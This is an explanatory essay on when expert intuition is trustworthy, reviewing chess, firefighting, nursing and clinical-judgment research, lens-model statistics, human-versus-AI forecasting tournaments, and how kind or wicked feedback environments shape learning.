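In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues tested how much deliberation improves a chess player's choice of move. Players thought aloud for five minutes about each tactical position, and a computer scored both the first move they mentioned and the one they finally chose. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836. Both groups' final moves were significantly better than their first ones, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players chose their first move 73 percent of the time in easy positions but only 22 percent of the time in difficult ones, where the weaker players did so about as often.

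Klein had written that experienced people "usually identify an effective option as the first one they consider". This is still partly right, because a later move can be better without the first one being bad, and a strong player who needed only a workable move in an easy position could often have played at once. But the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that thinking adds little after the first option comes to mind. In difficult positions, strong players dropped their first idea nearly four times in five, and their choices improved.

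The recognition-primed decision model is consistent with this because it includes a check. A player who imagines the first move, sees how it fails and turns to another is doing what Klein described. Much of the quality of the final decision then comes from the checking, and someone with no time to check loses that benefit.

Chassy and colleagues object that the first move a player mentions is not really a snap judgment, because players in earlier experiments of this kind spent two or three minutes orienting themselves before they proposed anything. The criticism is fair, but it probably strengthens the case for deliberation. If the first moves had already benefited from some thought, true snap judgments would likely have been even further behind the final choices.

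Medvegy and colleagues avoided this problem by making players commit to a move after 15 seconds. Across all three groups, the average rating on a five-point scale rose from 3.05 for the fast choice to 3.36 for the slow one. The masters' choices did not improve, and the researchers concluded that players at this level no longer benefit from extra time. Ten masters and four positions are weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference between groups in how much extra time helped was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and a five-point scale can miss small improvements. The grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee played many more moves, and they clearly played worse when they had less time.

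Raab and colleagues also concluded that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. The average rating of their players' moves rose from 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 without it. In tactical positions it rose from 2.22 to 3.11, or roughly from a move that might cause trouble to one that keeps the position balanced.

### When analysis helps less

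Extra time seems to help most when people can work through a problem in steps. In the experiment by Medvegy and colleagues, it improved moves in tactical positions, where a player can calculate concrete replies, but not significantly in strategic ones, where the aims are long-term. Dane and colleagues (2012), in *When should I trust my gut?*, studied two tasks that are hard to break into parts, one about basketball and one about whether designer handbags were genuine. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people with more expertise.

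Making experts more analytical can even worsen their judgments. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. All the listed features were present, but only some were relevant. Residents, the least experienced group, did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than with the photograph alone, presumably because it disrupted their routine for noticing what mattered. This suggests that a checklist that helps beginners may hinder experts. The experiment doesn't conflict with the chess results, because it varied how the doctors received the information rather than how long they could think.

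### Fires and hospital wards

Researchers have found it much harder to measure the quality of fast decisions outside games and laboratories. In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) improved on the fire interviews by putting head-mounted cameras on 23 British incident commanders. They filmed 33 incidents, including house fires, road crashes and storm damage. Within a day of each incident, they played the footage back to the commander and asked what he or she had been thinking.

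The researchers coded each stretch of activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. British guidance at the time assumed that commanders would do these in order, but in 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander went straight from the first assessment to action. On average, an incident contained about 41 instances of assessment and 17 of action, but fewer than six of planning. The pattern was similar whether or not the commander was short of time.

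This evidence supports Klein's claim that commanders seldom stop to weigh options, and it relies less on memory than his interviews did. It gives less support to his claim that they imagine an action before ordering it, since the researchers saw few signs of commanders anticipating what would happen next. The commanders may have done some of that thinking silently and too quickly to recall, even with the video.

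Cohen-Hatton and colleagues did not assess the quality of the decisions, but they found that commanders with more experience in their current role were more likely to act on a plan once they had formed it, instead of going back to gather more information. This could reflect skill or only confidence. The cameras have made descriptions of how commanders decide more trustworthy, but judgments of whether they decide well still rest mostly on their colleagues' opinions.

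The neonatal nurses who sensed infections before the blood tests came back are a more promising case, because the test results later show whether the nurses were right. Kahneman and Klein report that Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and used them to create a training program for new nurses. The cues are therefore unlikely to be a belief held only on one ward. But nurses at both hospitals could agree on a cue that is inaccurate, and Kahneman and Klein don't report how many infections the nurses missed or how often they suspected infection in a healthy infant.

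False alarms matter a great deal when a disease is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 infants on a ward develop an infection. The nurses sense 16 of these cases early, but they also wrongly suspect 49 (5 percent) of the 980 healthy infants. Only about a quarter of the infants they suspect are infected. Their suspicions would still justify a blood test, which is a small burden for catching 16 infections early, but not treatment without one. Someone who interviewed the nurses only about the 16 successes would conclude that they were almost never wrong. To learn how often they were wrong, researchers would have to record every suspicion before the test results arrived.

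## Why intuition needs an environment with reliable cues

Experience can teach people to recognize a pattern only if the pattern exists. A nurse, for example, can sense that an infant has an infection only if infected infants already look or behave differently from healthy ones. If they don't, thirty years on the ward won't teach her to tell them apart.

### Validity and certainty

Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if it has "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events", or between cues and the results of possible actions. *Environment validity* is how stable those relationships are, whether or not anyone has learned the cues or could name them.

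Validity depends on the particular judgment, so a single job can involve both high and low validity. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

An environment can be highly valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a Texas hold 'em player has two hearts in her hand, and two of the first three shared cards are also hearts. Nine of the 47 cards she hasn't seen are hearts, so the next card will be a heart 19 percent of the time. Those odds are the same every time this situation comes up, so a player who learns which bets are worth making at those odds will do better over thousands of hands. Kahneman and Klein also describe warfare as uncertain but valid, though poker is the safer example because anyone can calculate its odds.

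The price of a single stock is uncertain too, but public cues are almost useless for predicting it. If public information showed that a share would rise tomorrow, traders would buy it today until the price had already risen. An analyst may be good at judging whether a company's products will sell, but this doesn't help to predict the share price if other traders have reached the same conclusion. This argument is only approximate, and it doesn't apply to inside information, which is a very good cue.

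### The lens model

Psychologists measure the relation between cues, judgments and outcomes with the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. Suppose that a nurse looks at 200 infants and rates how ill each will be the next day. Researchers record her ratings, how ill the infants turn out to be, and three cues: skin tone, heart rate and how well the infant is feeding. They then fit two formulas to the same cues, one for the illness and one for the nurse's rating:

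illness = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₃ + error

rating = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + error

The *x*'s are the cues, and the researchers choose the weights *a* and *b* that minimize the errors. The *b*'s describe how much each cue seems to matter to the nurse, and the *a*'s describe how much it should matter.

The nurse's accuracy is the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes, which is 1 if they rise exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relation. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker showed that it breaks down as follows:

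*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

| Symbol | Correlation between | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | The judgments and the outcomes | Accuracy, or achievement |
| *R*ₑ | The first formula's predictions and the outcomes | Predictability of the environment |
| *R*ₛ | The second formula's predictions and the judgments | Consistency of the judge |
| *G* | The two formulas' predictions | Matching |
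| *C* | The two formulas' errors | Nonlinear component |

Suppose a judge weights the cues almost correctly (*G* = 0.9), is fairly consistent (*R*ₛ = 0.8) and knows nothing beyond what the formulas capture (*C* = 0). The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.65, when *R*ₑ is 0.9, but only 0.22 when *R*ₑ is 0.3.

Consistency doesn't help if the cues are worthless. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about how the stars affect people. The astrologer's consistency (*R*ₛ) could be close to 1 even if their accuracy is zero.

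If the second formula, which predicts the judge's ratings, replaces the judge, it gives the same answer whenever the cues are the same, so *R*ₛ becomes 1. Accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.81 in the first environment and from 0.22 to 0.27 in the second. This is surprising because the researchers built the formula using only the judge's own weights, without any information about outcomes. It can still do better because people get tired or distracted and rate the same case differently on different days, while the formula applies their general policy consistently. Researchers call this method *bootstrapping*.

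The judge can still outperform the model if *C* is above zero, which happens when the judge uses a valid cue the researchers didn't list or a combination of cues that a weighted sum can't represent. For example, a fast heartbeat might be a bad sign only in an infant who is also feeding poorly. If researchers had built a lens model of the neonatal nurses from textbook cues alone, much of the nurses' special skill would have appeared in *C*.

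| | *R*ₑ = 0.9 | *R*ₑ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, *C* = 0 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Formula built from the judge's ratings | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Judge, *C* = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

In the second environment, a judge with a *C* of 0.5 is nearly twice as accurate as the formula, and would beat it even with a *C* of 0.1. In the first environment, a judge would need a *C* above 0.62 to beat the formula, because the listed cues already explain most of the outcome.

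A low *R*ₑ can therefore mean that the outcome is unpredictable, or only that the researchers listed the wrong cues. A high *R*ₑ is easier to interpret, because if a formula keeps predicting new cases well, the environment must be at least that valid.

### Clinicians against their own formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested bootstrapping on judgments that Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per profile, and rated how psychotic each patient seemed. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed they had to read such a profile as a whole. If they were right, a weighted sum of the separate scores should have been a poor substitute.

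For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The clinician's accuracy was 0.28, compared with 0.31 for the formula built from that clinician's ratings. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they came from. When Goldberg built formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

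The improvement was reliable but small. There wasn't much room for a larger one, because even the best possible weights for the 11 scores gave an accuracy of only 0.46, and the best clinician reached 0.39.

Goldberg found that averaging worked better still. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a formula built from that average. One person's lapses tend to cancel out another's, so averaging left little inconsistency for a formula to remove. But it requires 29 people to rate every patient.

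Kahneman and Klein write that the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's main result is that human judgments are very noisy. Noise probably explains most of the result, but *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, which isn't quite the same as consistency. A clinician who applied a complicated and useless rule the same way every time would also score below 1. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, also casts doubt on this explanation, arguing that even formulas with random weights do better than real judges, provided that someone has first coded each cue to point in the right direction. If so, a formula can beat an expert without capturing how the expert weights the cues. Knowing which cues matter, and in which direction, may be most of what the expert contributes.

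### Evidence from many judgment tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 environments and almost 320,000 judgments. The journal version (2008) covers 249 environments. In the 2007 version, judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and formulas built from their judgments would have averaged 0.64.

The results look rather different for experts:

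| Average | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of environments | 200 | 27 |
| Predictability, *R*ₑ | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Matching, *G* | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Consistency, *R*ₛ | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear component, *C* | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy, *r* | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Advantage of the judge's own formula | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Experts and novices did not differ significantly in accuracy, though the experts faced different and less predictable tasks. The experts' *C* was much higher, and the formula's advantage almost disappeared, as one would expect if experts notice things that researchers leave out of their models. *C* was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when they received them as a list of numbers (0.03). Naturalistic researchers have long complained that laboratory tasks remove this part of the job.

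*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies. This matters particularly for comparisons between subgroups. The expert figures come from only 27 environments.

Across all the tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with matching but only 0.40 with predictability, and Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that predictability explained little of the difference in accuracy. This result may understate the importance of the environment. Predictability limits accuracy most when it is low, and the average *R*ₑ in these studies was high, at 0.79. About four in five of the tasks came from laboratories, where the researchers could decide how predictable to make them. In the field studies, judges were also more consistent where the environment was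 more predictable (a correlation of 0.52). Outside the laboratory, an unpredictable environment may therefore reduce accuracy both by giving people weak cues and by making them use those cues inconsistently.

### Experts against the best available formula

A formula that researchers fit to actual outcomes is harder for experts to outpredict than one built from an expert's own judgments. Kahneman and Klein cite a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared predictions from such formulas with those of clinicians. The formulas were better in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, while 65 showed no difference. Formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

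In studies comparing clinicians with formulas, most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too, so Kahneman and Klein do not conclude that clinicians are bad at thinking. They also point out that there is no evidence in these studies of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. In their view, a formula has an advantage when cues are weak because statistical analysis can detect a faint relationship that a person would miss, and the formula then applies it every time.

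In a university admissions case described in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, the admissions committee's ratings of students had a correlation of just 0.19 with the ratings that faculty gave them later. A formula explained four times as much of the variation, but its correlation was still only about 0.38. Both correlations were probably low because applications contain little information about how a student will turn out. Psychologists who see such results often conclude instead that formulas are a poor method and that someone must have picked the wrong judges.

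Formulas also outperform people at the other extreme, where the environment is so predictable that people err mainly when their attention lapses. Kahneman and Klein give the example of automatic trains in airports. An expert has the best chance of beating a formula in environments between these extremes, where the cues are strong enough to learn but hard to list or measure.

Naturalistic researchers reply that it is rarely possible to build a good formula in the settings they study. Kahneman and Klein agree on five requirements:

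- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable way to measure the outcome
- a body of similar cases
- enough benefit to justify the cost
- little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete

Lending meets these requirements well, whereas firefighting meets hardly any of them. A bank has records of thousands of loans and knows which borrowers failed to repay. Formulas have largely replaced loan officers, and Kahneman and Klein consider the result fairer, faster and cheaper.

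Even a successful formula needs people to supervise it in case conditions change, and people tend to become less vigilant once a machine makes the decisions. This is a good argument against forcing formulas on every profession. But the lack of a usable formula doesn't show that the expert is accurate, since the shortage of records that makes a formula hard to build also makes the expert hard to check.

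### Which professions develop expertise

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions and sorted them by whether experienced people performed well. Kahneman and Klein give his lists:

| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
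| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most of the successful professions judge physical objects or work with formal systems, while most of the unsuccessful ones predict what people will do. Shanteau identified task features that separated the two lists, including predictable outcomes, good feedback, plenty of experience and a subject that doesn't change while being judged. A soil sample meets that last condition, but a patient or a market doesn't. Test pilots are an exception, since they are on the successful list even though they work in changing conditions.

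The lists fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of validity. Personnel selectors, for example, may perform poorly because the outcome is hard to predict or because they never learn how rejected applicants would have done. The mixed group also shows that a job title is too broad a category. Auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

### Whether the argument is circular

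The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting long-range forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated experts. The experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein write that this outcome was not obvious when he began. They infer from the experts' consistent failure that "the problem is in the environment", and that making such forecasts accurately is impossible.

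This reasoning risks being circular. If we call an environment unpredictable because experts fail in it, we can't then use its unpredictability to explain why they fail. The theory would fit any result, because every success would indicate high validity and every failure low validity. Collins takes a similar step in *Expertise*, a chapter of course notes on decision making, when he treats the lack of evidence for expert stock pickers as a sign that the stock market has low validity. He also gives the argument that prices already reflect public information, which doesn't depend on how well anyone performs.

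Tetlock's result, as Kahneman and Klein report it, is also weaker evidence than they suggest. If experts only match newspaper readers, their extra knowledge isn't helping, but both groups could still be beating chance by using the same public cues.

Experts can also fail in an environment with valid cues. Kahneman and Klein describe baseball scouts who had plenty of opportunity to learn but paid too much attention to how a player looked and too little to variables that mattered. This example fits poorly with their claim that people will normally find simple, valid cues if they get enough practice and fast feedback.

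Collins cites a 1991 experiment in which 72 business students played 20 rounds of a game about buying a company. In the standard version, the company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, who knows the value and accepts any offer at least that high. The buyer doesn't know the value but can run the company better, so it is worth 50 percent more to the buyer. A seemingly sensible offer of $60 loses money on average, because the owner accepts it only if the company is worth $60 or less. Such a company is worth $30 on average to the owner, and so $45 to the buyer. Any other offer above zero also loses money on average, so the best offer is nothing, but only five students worked this out.

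The rules never changed, so the students' failure doesn't show that the environment was unpredictable. Collins thinks the experiment met the conditions for developing expertise, but this is debatable because twenty rounds is not prolonged practice and the results of single rounds were misleading. A buyer who got the company for $60, for example, would still make a profit a third of the time. The experiment shows that it is unsafe to infer from people's failure that there was nothing to learn.

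To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need evidence of an environment's validity that doesn't depend on how well its experts perform. Sometimes they can infer validity from what they know about causes. Heat weakens a floor before it collapses, and an infection affects the body before a test detects it, so both probably have early signs. For politics, Kahneman and Klein offer a thought experiment in which the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao are female. The 20th century would have gone very differently, and no one could have predicted the eggs' sex. This supports the view that politics is unpredictable, but it applies better to the course of a dictatorship than to something like the size of a country's population.

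Another independent way to check for valid cues is to test whether a formula can predict new cases. If it can, valid cues exist, even if every expert has missed them. A formula's failure is much weaker evidence that there are none, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong variables.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Researchers can also see whether anyone else does better on the same kind of question. They can use forecasting tournaments, where many people and AI systems give probabilities for events and are scored once the outcomes are known.

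Forecasting results suggest that world events over the next few months are fairly predictable. Forecasts can be graded by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.081 and the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

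A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive.

Good calibration doesn't prove that forecasters can tell one case from another either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. But a forecaster who knows that 30 percent of events of a certain kind happen can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30 percent every time.

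Repeated differences in skill are better evidence that an environment has valid cues. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by a statistically significant margin in three of the four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. In the last of these they led by 20 points per question. No team could keep winning like this at predicting coin flips, so the questions must have had valid cues that the professionals used better than the AI systems did.

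The bots then caught up. The professionals' lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 points that summer, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The near tie alone is not evidence of validity, since two teams guessing at random would also tie. The bots' improvement is more informative. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but Wilson's figures support his view. Anyone who took the bots' poor results in 2025 as a sign that the questions were unpredictable would have been wrong. Tetlock's experts may likewise have missed cues that someone else could use.

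Counting people and AI systems as two independent confirmations would be a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar tie on the institute's own benchmark, where some questions come with a current market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on that benchmark scored worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. People and AI systems could therefore tie partly because both rely on the same price. The price must still contain useful information, so this doesn't undermine the case for validity.

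The larger gap is in the time horizon. Metaculus's 2026 questions were typically about things like how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, while Tetlock's experts were making long-range forecasts. Small accidents have more time to build up over ten years than over three months, so success at the short questions is weak evidence about the long ones. Kahneman and Klein may well be right that nobody can foresee which governments will fall or which wars will start in a decade, but the validity of long-term forecasting depends on what is being forecast. For example, a rough estimate of how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 20 years can start with a count of its 20-year-olds today.

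## What feedback must be like for intuition to form

An infant's skin tone may reliably signal infection, but a nurse can't learn the signal if she never finds out which infants were infected. So Kahneman and Klein also require prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. Even that is not enough if the feedback covers only some cases, or if the judgment causes the outcome. People with faulty feedback often become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate.

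### Enough cases

People need less practice when the cues are stronger. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for chess masters, but point out that a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sign raises the chance of a floor collapsing from 10 percent to 60 percent. A standard statistical test would usually detect the difference from about a dozen fires with the sign and a dozen without it. If the sign only raised the chance from 1 percent to 2 percent, the test would need more than 2,000 fires of each kind, more than any commander will see.

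Commanders can add to their experience by imagining fires and talking about them with colleagues. Talking probably helps them learn about rare events that a colleague has seen. Imagining is less reliable, because an imagined fire behaves however the commander already thinks fires behave.

### Prompt and clear outcomes

A fire captain who orders his crew off a floor learns within minutes whether it collapses, but a psychotherapist may not learn for years how a patient fared, and by then many other things have happened to the patient. Kahneman and Klein think that psychotherapists, finance professionals and intelligence analysts are prone to overconfidence because they get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Their success at the short-term tasks makes them feel competent at the long-term ones too.

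Unclear feedback is a problem even when it comes quickly. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe the psychologist Berndt Brehmer's explanation of why people learn less from everyday experience than from teaching or laboratory tasks. In everyday life, people may not know that there is anything to learn, what it is, or whether they have learned it. As an example, Einhorn and Hogarth ask what, if anything, the United States learned from the Vietnam War.

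Luck can also make a clear outcome misleading. Decision theorists advise people to judge a decision by the process behind it, since a good decision can turn out badly. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people can do this, because the quality of a process is harder to see than an outcome. Luck averages out over many cases, but a career may not contain enough of them. If 1,000 fund managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 55 of them would beat it in at least eight years out of ten by chance, and they would have good reason to feel skilled.

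### Outcomes that nobody sees

A personnel manager finds out how the people she hires perform, but almost never how the people she rejected would have performed. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth built a mathematical model of such tasks. It combined the accuracy of the judgments with the share of candidates who would succeed, the share selected, and any effect of selection on success. In the model, people with poor judgment could become and remain overconfident under a wide range of conditions.

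In an invented example, 60 of 100 applicants would do well in the job. The manager has no skill at choosing among them, so the 20 she hires are no better than a random sample, and 12 of them would do well. She also gives every new employee a good mentor, which helps four of the other eight succeed, so she sees 16 of her 20 choices do well. She never learns that 48 of the 80 people she rejected would have done well even without a mentor. Her confidence grows with each round of hiring because she sees about 16 more successes.

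Memory makes this worse. According to Einhorn and Hogarth, people tend to remember how many times something happened rather than what fraction of the time it happened. To work out that fraction, the manager would have to pay as much attention to her failures as to her successes.

### The physician who spread typhoid

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell a story by the medical author Lewis Thomas. In the early 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his forecasts. The forecasts always came true, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

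A doctor with no skill could easily have earned such a reputation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the patients on a ward of 100 will get typhoid whatever the doctor does. He picks 20 patients at random, feels their tongues and predicts typhoid for all of them. His fingers infect 70 percent of the ones who would otherwise have stayed well.

| | Typhoid predicted | Typhoid not predicted |
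|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 20 | 80 |
| Fall ill if he doesn't wash his hands | 14 | 4 |
| Fall ill if he washes his hands | 1 | 4 |

If *b* is the share of patients who would fall ill anyway and *t* is the chance that his touch infects one of the others, the share of his predictions that come true is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*t* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.72

This formula does not depend on the doctor's ability to recognize typhoid. Complete records would not have revealed that his predictions were worthless. A colleague who followed all 100 patients would have found that he predicted 14 of the 18 cases, and that the patients he worried about were 14 times as likely to fall ill as the rest. The problem would have become apparent only if he had washed his hands.

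The calculation assumes that he touched only the patients he already suspected. If he had felt every tongue on the ward and declared most patients healthy, many of them would have fallen ill too, and his reputation would have suffered. Thomas published the story in 1983, many decades after the events, so it is better evidence that such an error is possible than that it is common.

Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. He could find out by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. But if his intuition is right, the experiment will cost him money, so he may reasonably choose not to run it. The doctor could easily have tested his own intuition by washing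 his hands, but he would first have had to suspect that they were spreading the disease.

Acting on a judgment can also remove the evidence of whether it was right. If a doctor treats an infant at the first suspicion of infection and the infant recovers, the treatment may have worked or the infant may never have been infected. A blood sample taken before treatment gives the neonatal nurses much better feedback, because acting on their suspicions can't change the result. Fire captains have a similar advantage, since a weakened floor will collapse whether or not the crew has left.

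### The learning setting and the target setting

Robin Hogarth used the typhoid story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a *wicked* learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth and colleagues later redefined both terms by comparing the *learning setting*, where a person gains experience, with the *target setting*, where they apply the resulting judgment. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise, and wicked if it differs systematically.

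Their main example is a manager who uses a test to select job applicants. She has seen how past applicants' scores related to their performance, and now she has to judge new applicants. The researchers distinguish six cases.

| Case | How L and T are related | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They are identical | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | They are the same except for random noise | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
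| C (wicked) | L lacks some of what is in T | The manager never sees how people with scores below 10 perform, because she doesn't hire them |
| D (wicked) | T lacks some of what is in L | The local university has lowered its admission standards, so the best candidates no longer apply, and the manager doesn't know |
| E (wicked) | They overlap, but something has distorted L | Everyone she hires gets special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance |
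| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | She judges applicants by their physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

The typhoid doctor is an example of case E. Hogarth and colleagues also use case E for a manager who has the problems of cases C and D at once.

Whether missing data or a changed pool does any harm depends on what the manager wants to know. In case C, her experience is still a good guide to new applicants who score above 10, but she can't learn from it whether 10 is the right cutoff. She may also conclude that the test is useless, because scores explain less of the difference in performance among people who all scored well than they would among all applicants. In case D, she may still be right about what a given score means, but she will expect the new group to be better than it is.

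Case F is a poor fit for the framework. If appearance has never been related to performance, the manager lacks a valid cue, and her learning setting may still match her target setting. A clearer example would be a manager who has only hired waiters and now has to choose pilots.

Random noise makes judgments less accurate without biasing them in a particular direction, so case B still counts as kind. A stock trader, for example, gets prompt and complete feedback from the share price every day, but has almost no valid cues to learn. Hogarth and colleagues accept that judgments in a very noisy kind environment may be less accurate than judgments in some wicked ones, such as case C. This seems to conflict with their claim that a kind environment is necessary for accurate judgment. A safer claim is that people need a kind environment to take their experience at face value.

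More experience reduces random error but does not correct a systematic mismatch. The unskilled manager who mentors everyone she hires sees 80 percent of them succeed. The standard error of that rate (the typical size of a chance error) is about 9 percentage points after 20 hires and less than 1 point after 2,000. But only 60 percent of her choices would have succeeded without a mentor. If she uses her record to predict the success rate in a branch without mentors, her estimate will still be about 20 points too high after 2,000 hires, and she will be much more certain of it than after 20.

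A changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change from past experience, as they learn the seasons. The two-settings version of the theory neglects delay and ambiguity, which Hogarth's original definition at least partly covered. Even if a psychotherapist's future patients are exactly like past ones, that similarity won't help the therapist develop sound intuition if the outcomes take ten years to arrive.

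### Survivorship, censoring and the hot stove effect

Learning from a distorted sample causes several well-known errors. One is *survivorship bias*, in which failures drop out of sight. Hogarth and colleagues mention companies that close their worst mutual funds. If a company closes five funds that returned nothing and keeps five that returned 10 percent, its remaining funds show an average past return of 10 percent, although the average across all ten was 5 percent. Similarly, a journalist who studies only successful businesses may find that most had bold leaders, without noticing that the failed businesses had them too.

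An outcome is *censored* when a person learns that it reached some limit but not how far past that limit it would have gone. *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (Feiler, 2012) gives the example of a firm that stocks 100 units of a product, sells out, and doesn't know how many more it could have sold. Managers have the same trouble with employees who finish all the work they are given. When everyone has the same workload, the most capable people reach the limit most often, so their manager underestimates them the most.

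In seven studies, Feiler found that people relied too heavily on the censored results, even when they were fully aware of the censoring. The bias was larger when the limit cut off more of the outcomes and when the outcomes varied more.

Acting on a biased estimate can make the next one worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that daily demand for a product follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A shopkeeper who stocks 100 units will sell an average of 92. If she takes this as the demand and stocks 92, her average sales will fall to about 87. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, warn more generally that experience can create a false belief and that acting on the belief can then reinforce it.

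People avoid options that turned out badly at first, so they don't find out when the bad result was a fluke. This is called the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. If an option turns out well at first, people try it again and soon discover whether they were too optimistic. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offer this as an alternative explanation for why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and resist change.

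The effect can occur even when no one avoids an option completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a person who tries an option twice. Its payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the first two payoffs is positive, the person tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The person then averages all the payoffs. Across many such people, these final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7 percent of them are negative.

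Comparing someone whose first two tries average +1 with someone whose first two average −1 shows why. Their totals are +2 and −2, and later tries add nothing on average. After 12 tries, the lucky person's average is expected to be about +0.17 (2/12), while the unlucky person, who makes only 3 tries, is expected to average about −0.67 (−2/3). The later tries dilute the good first impression much more than the bad one.

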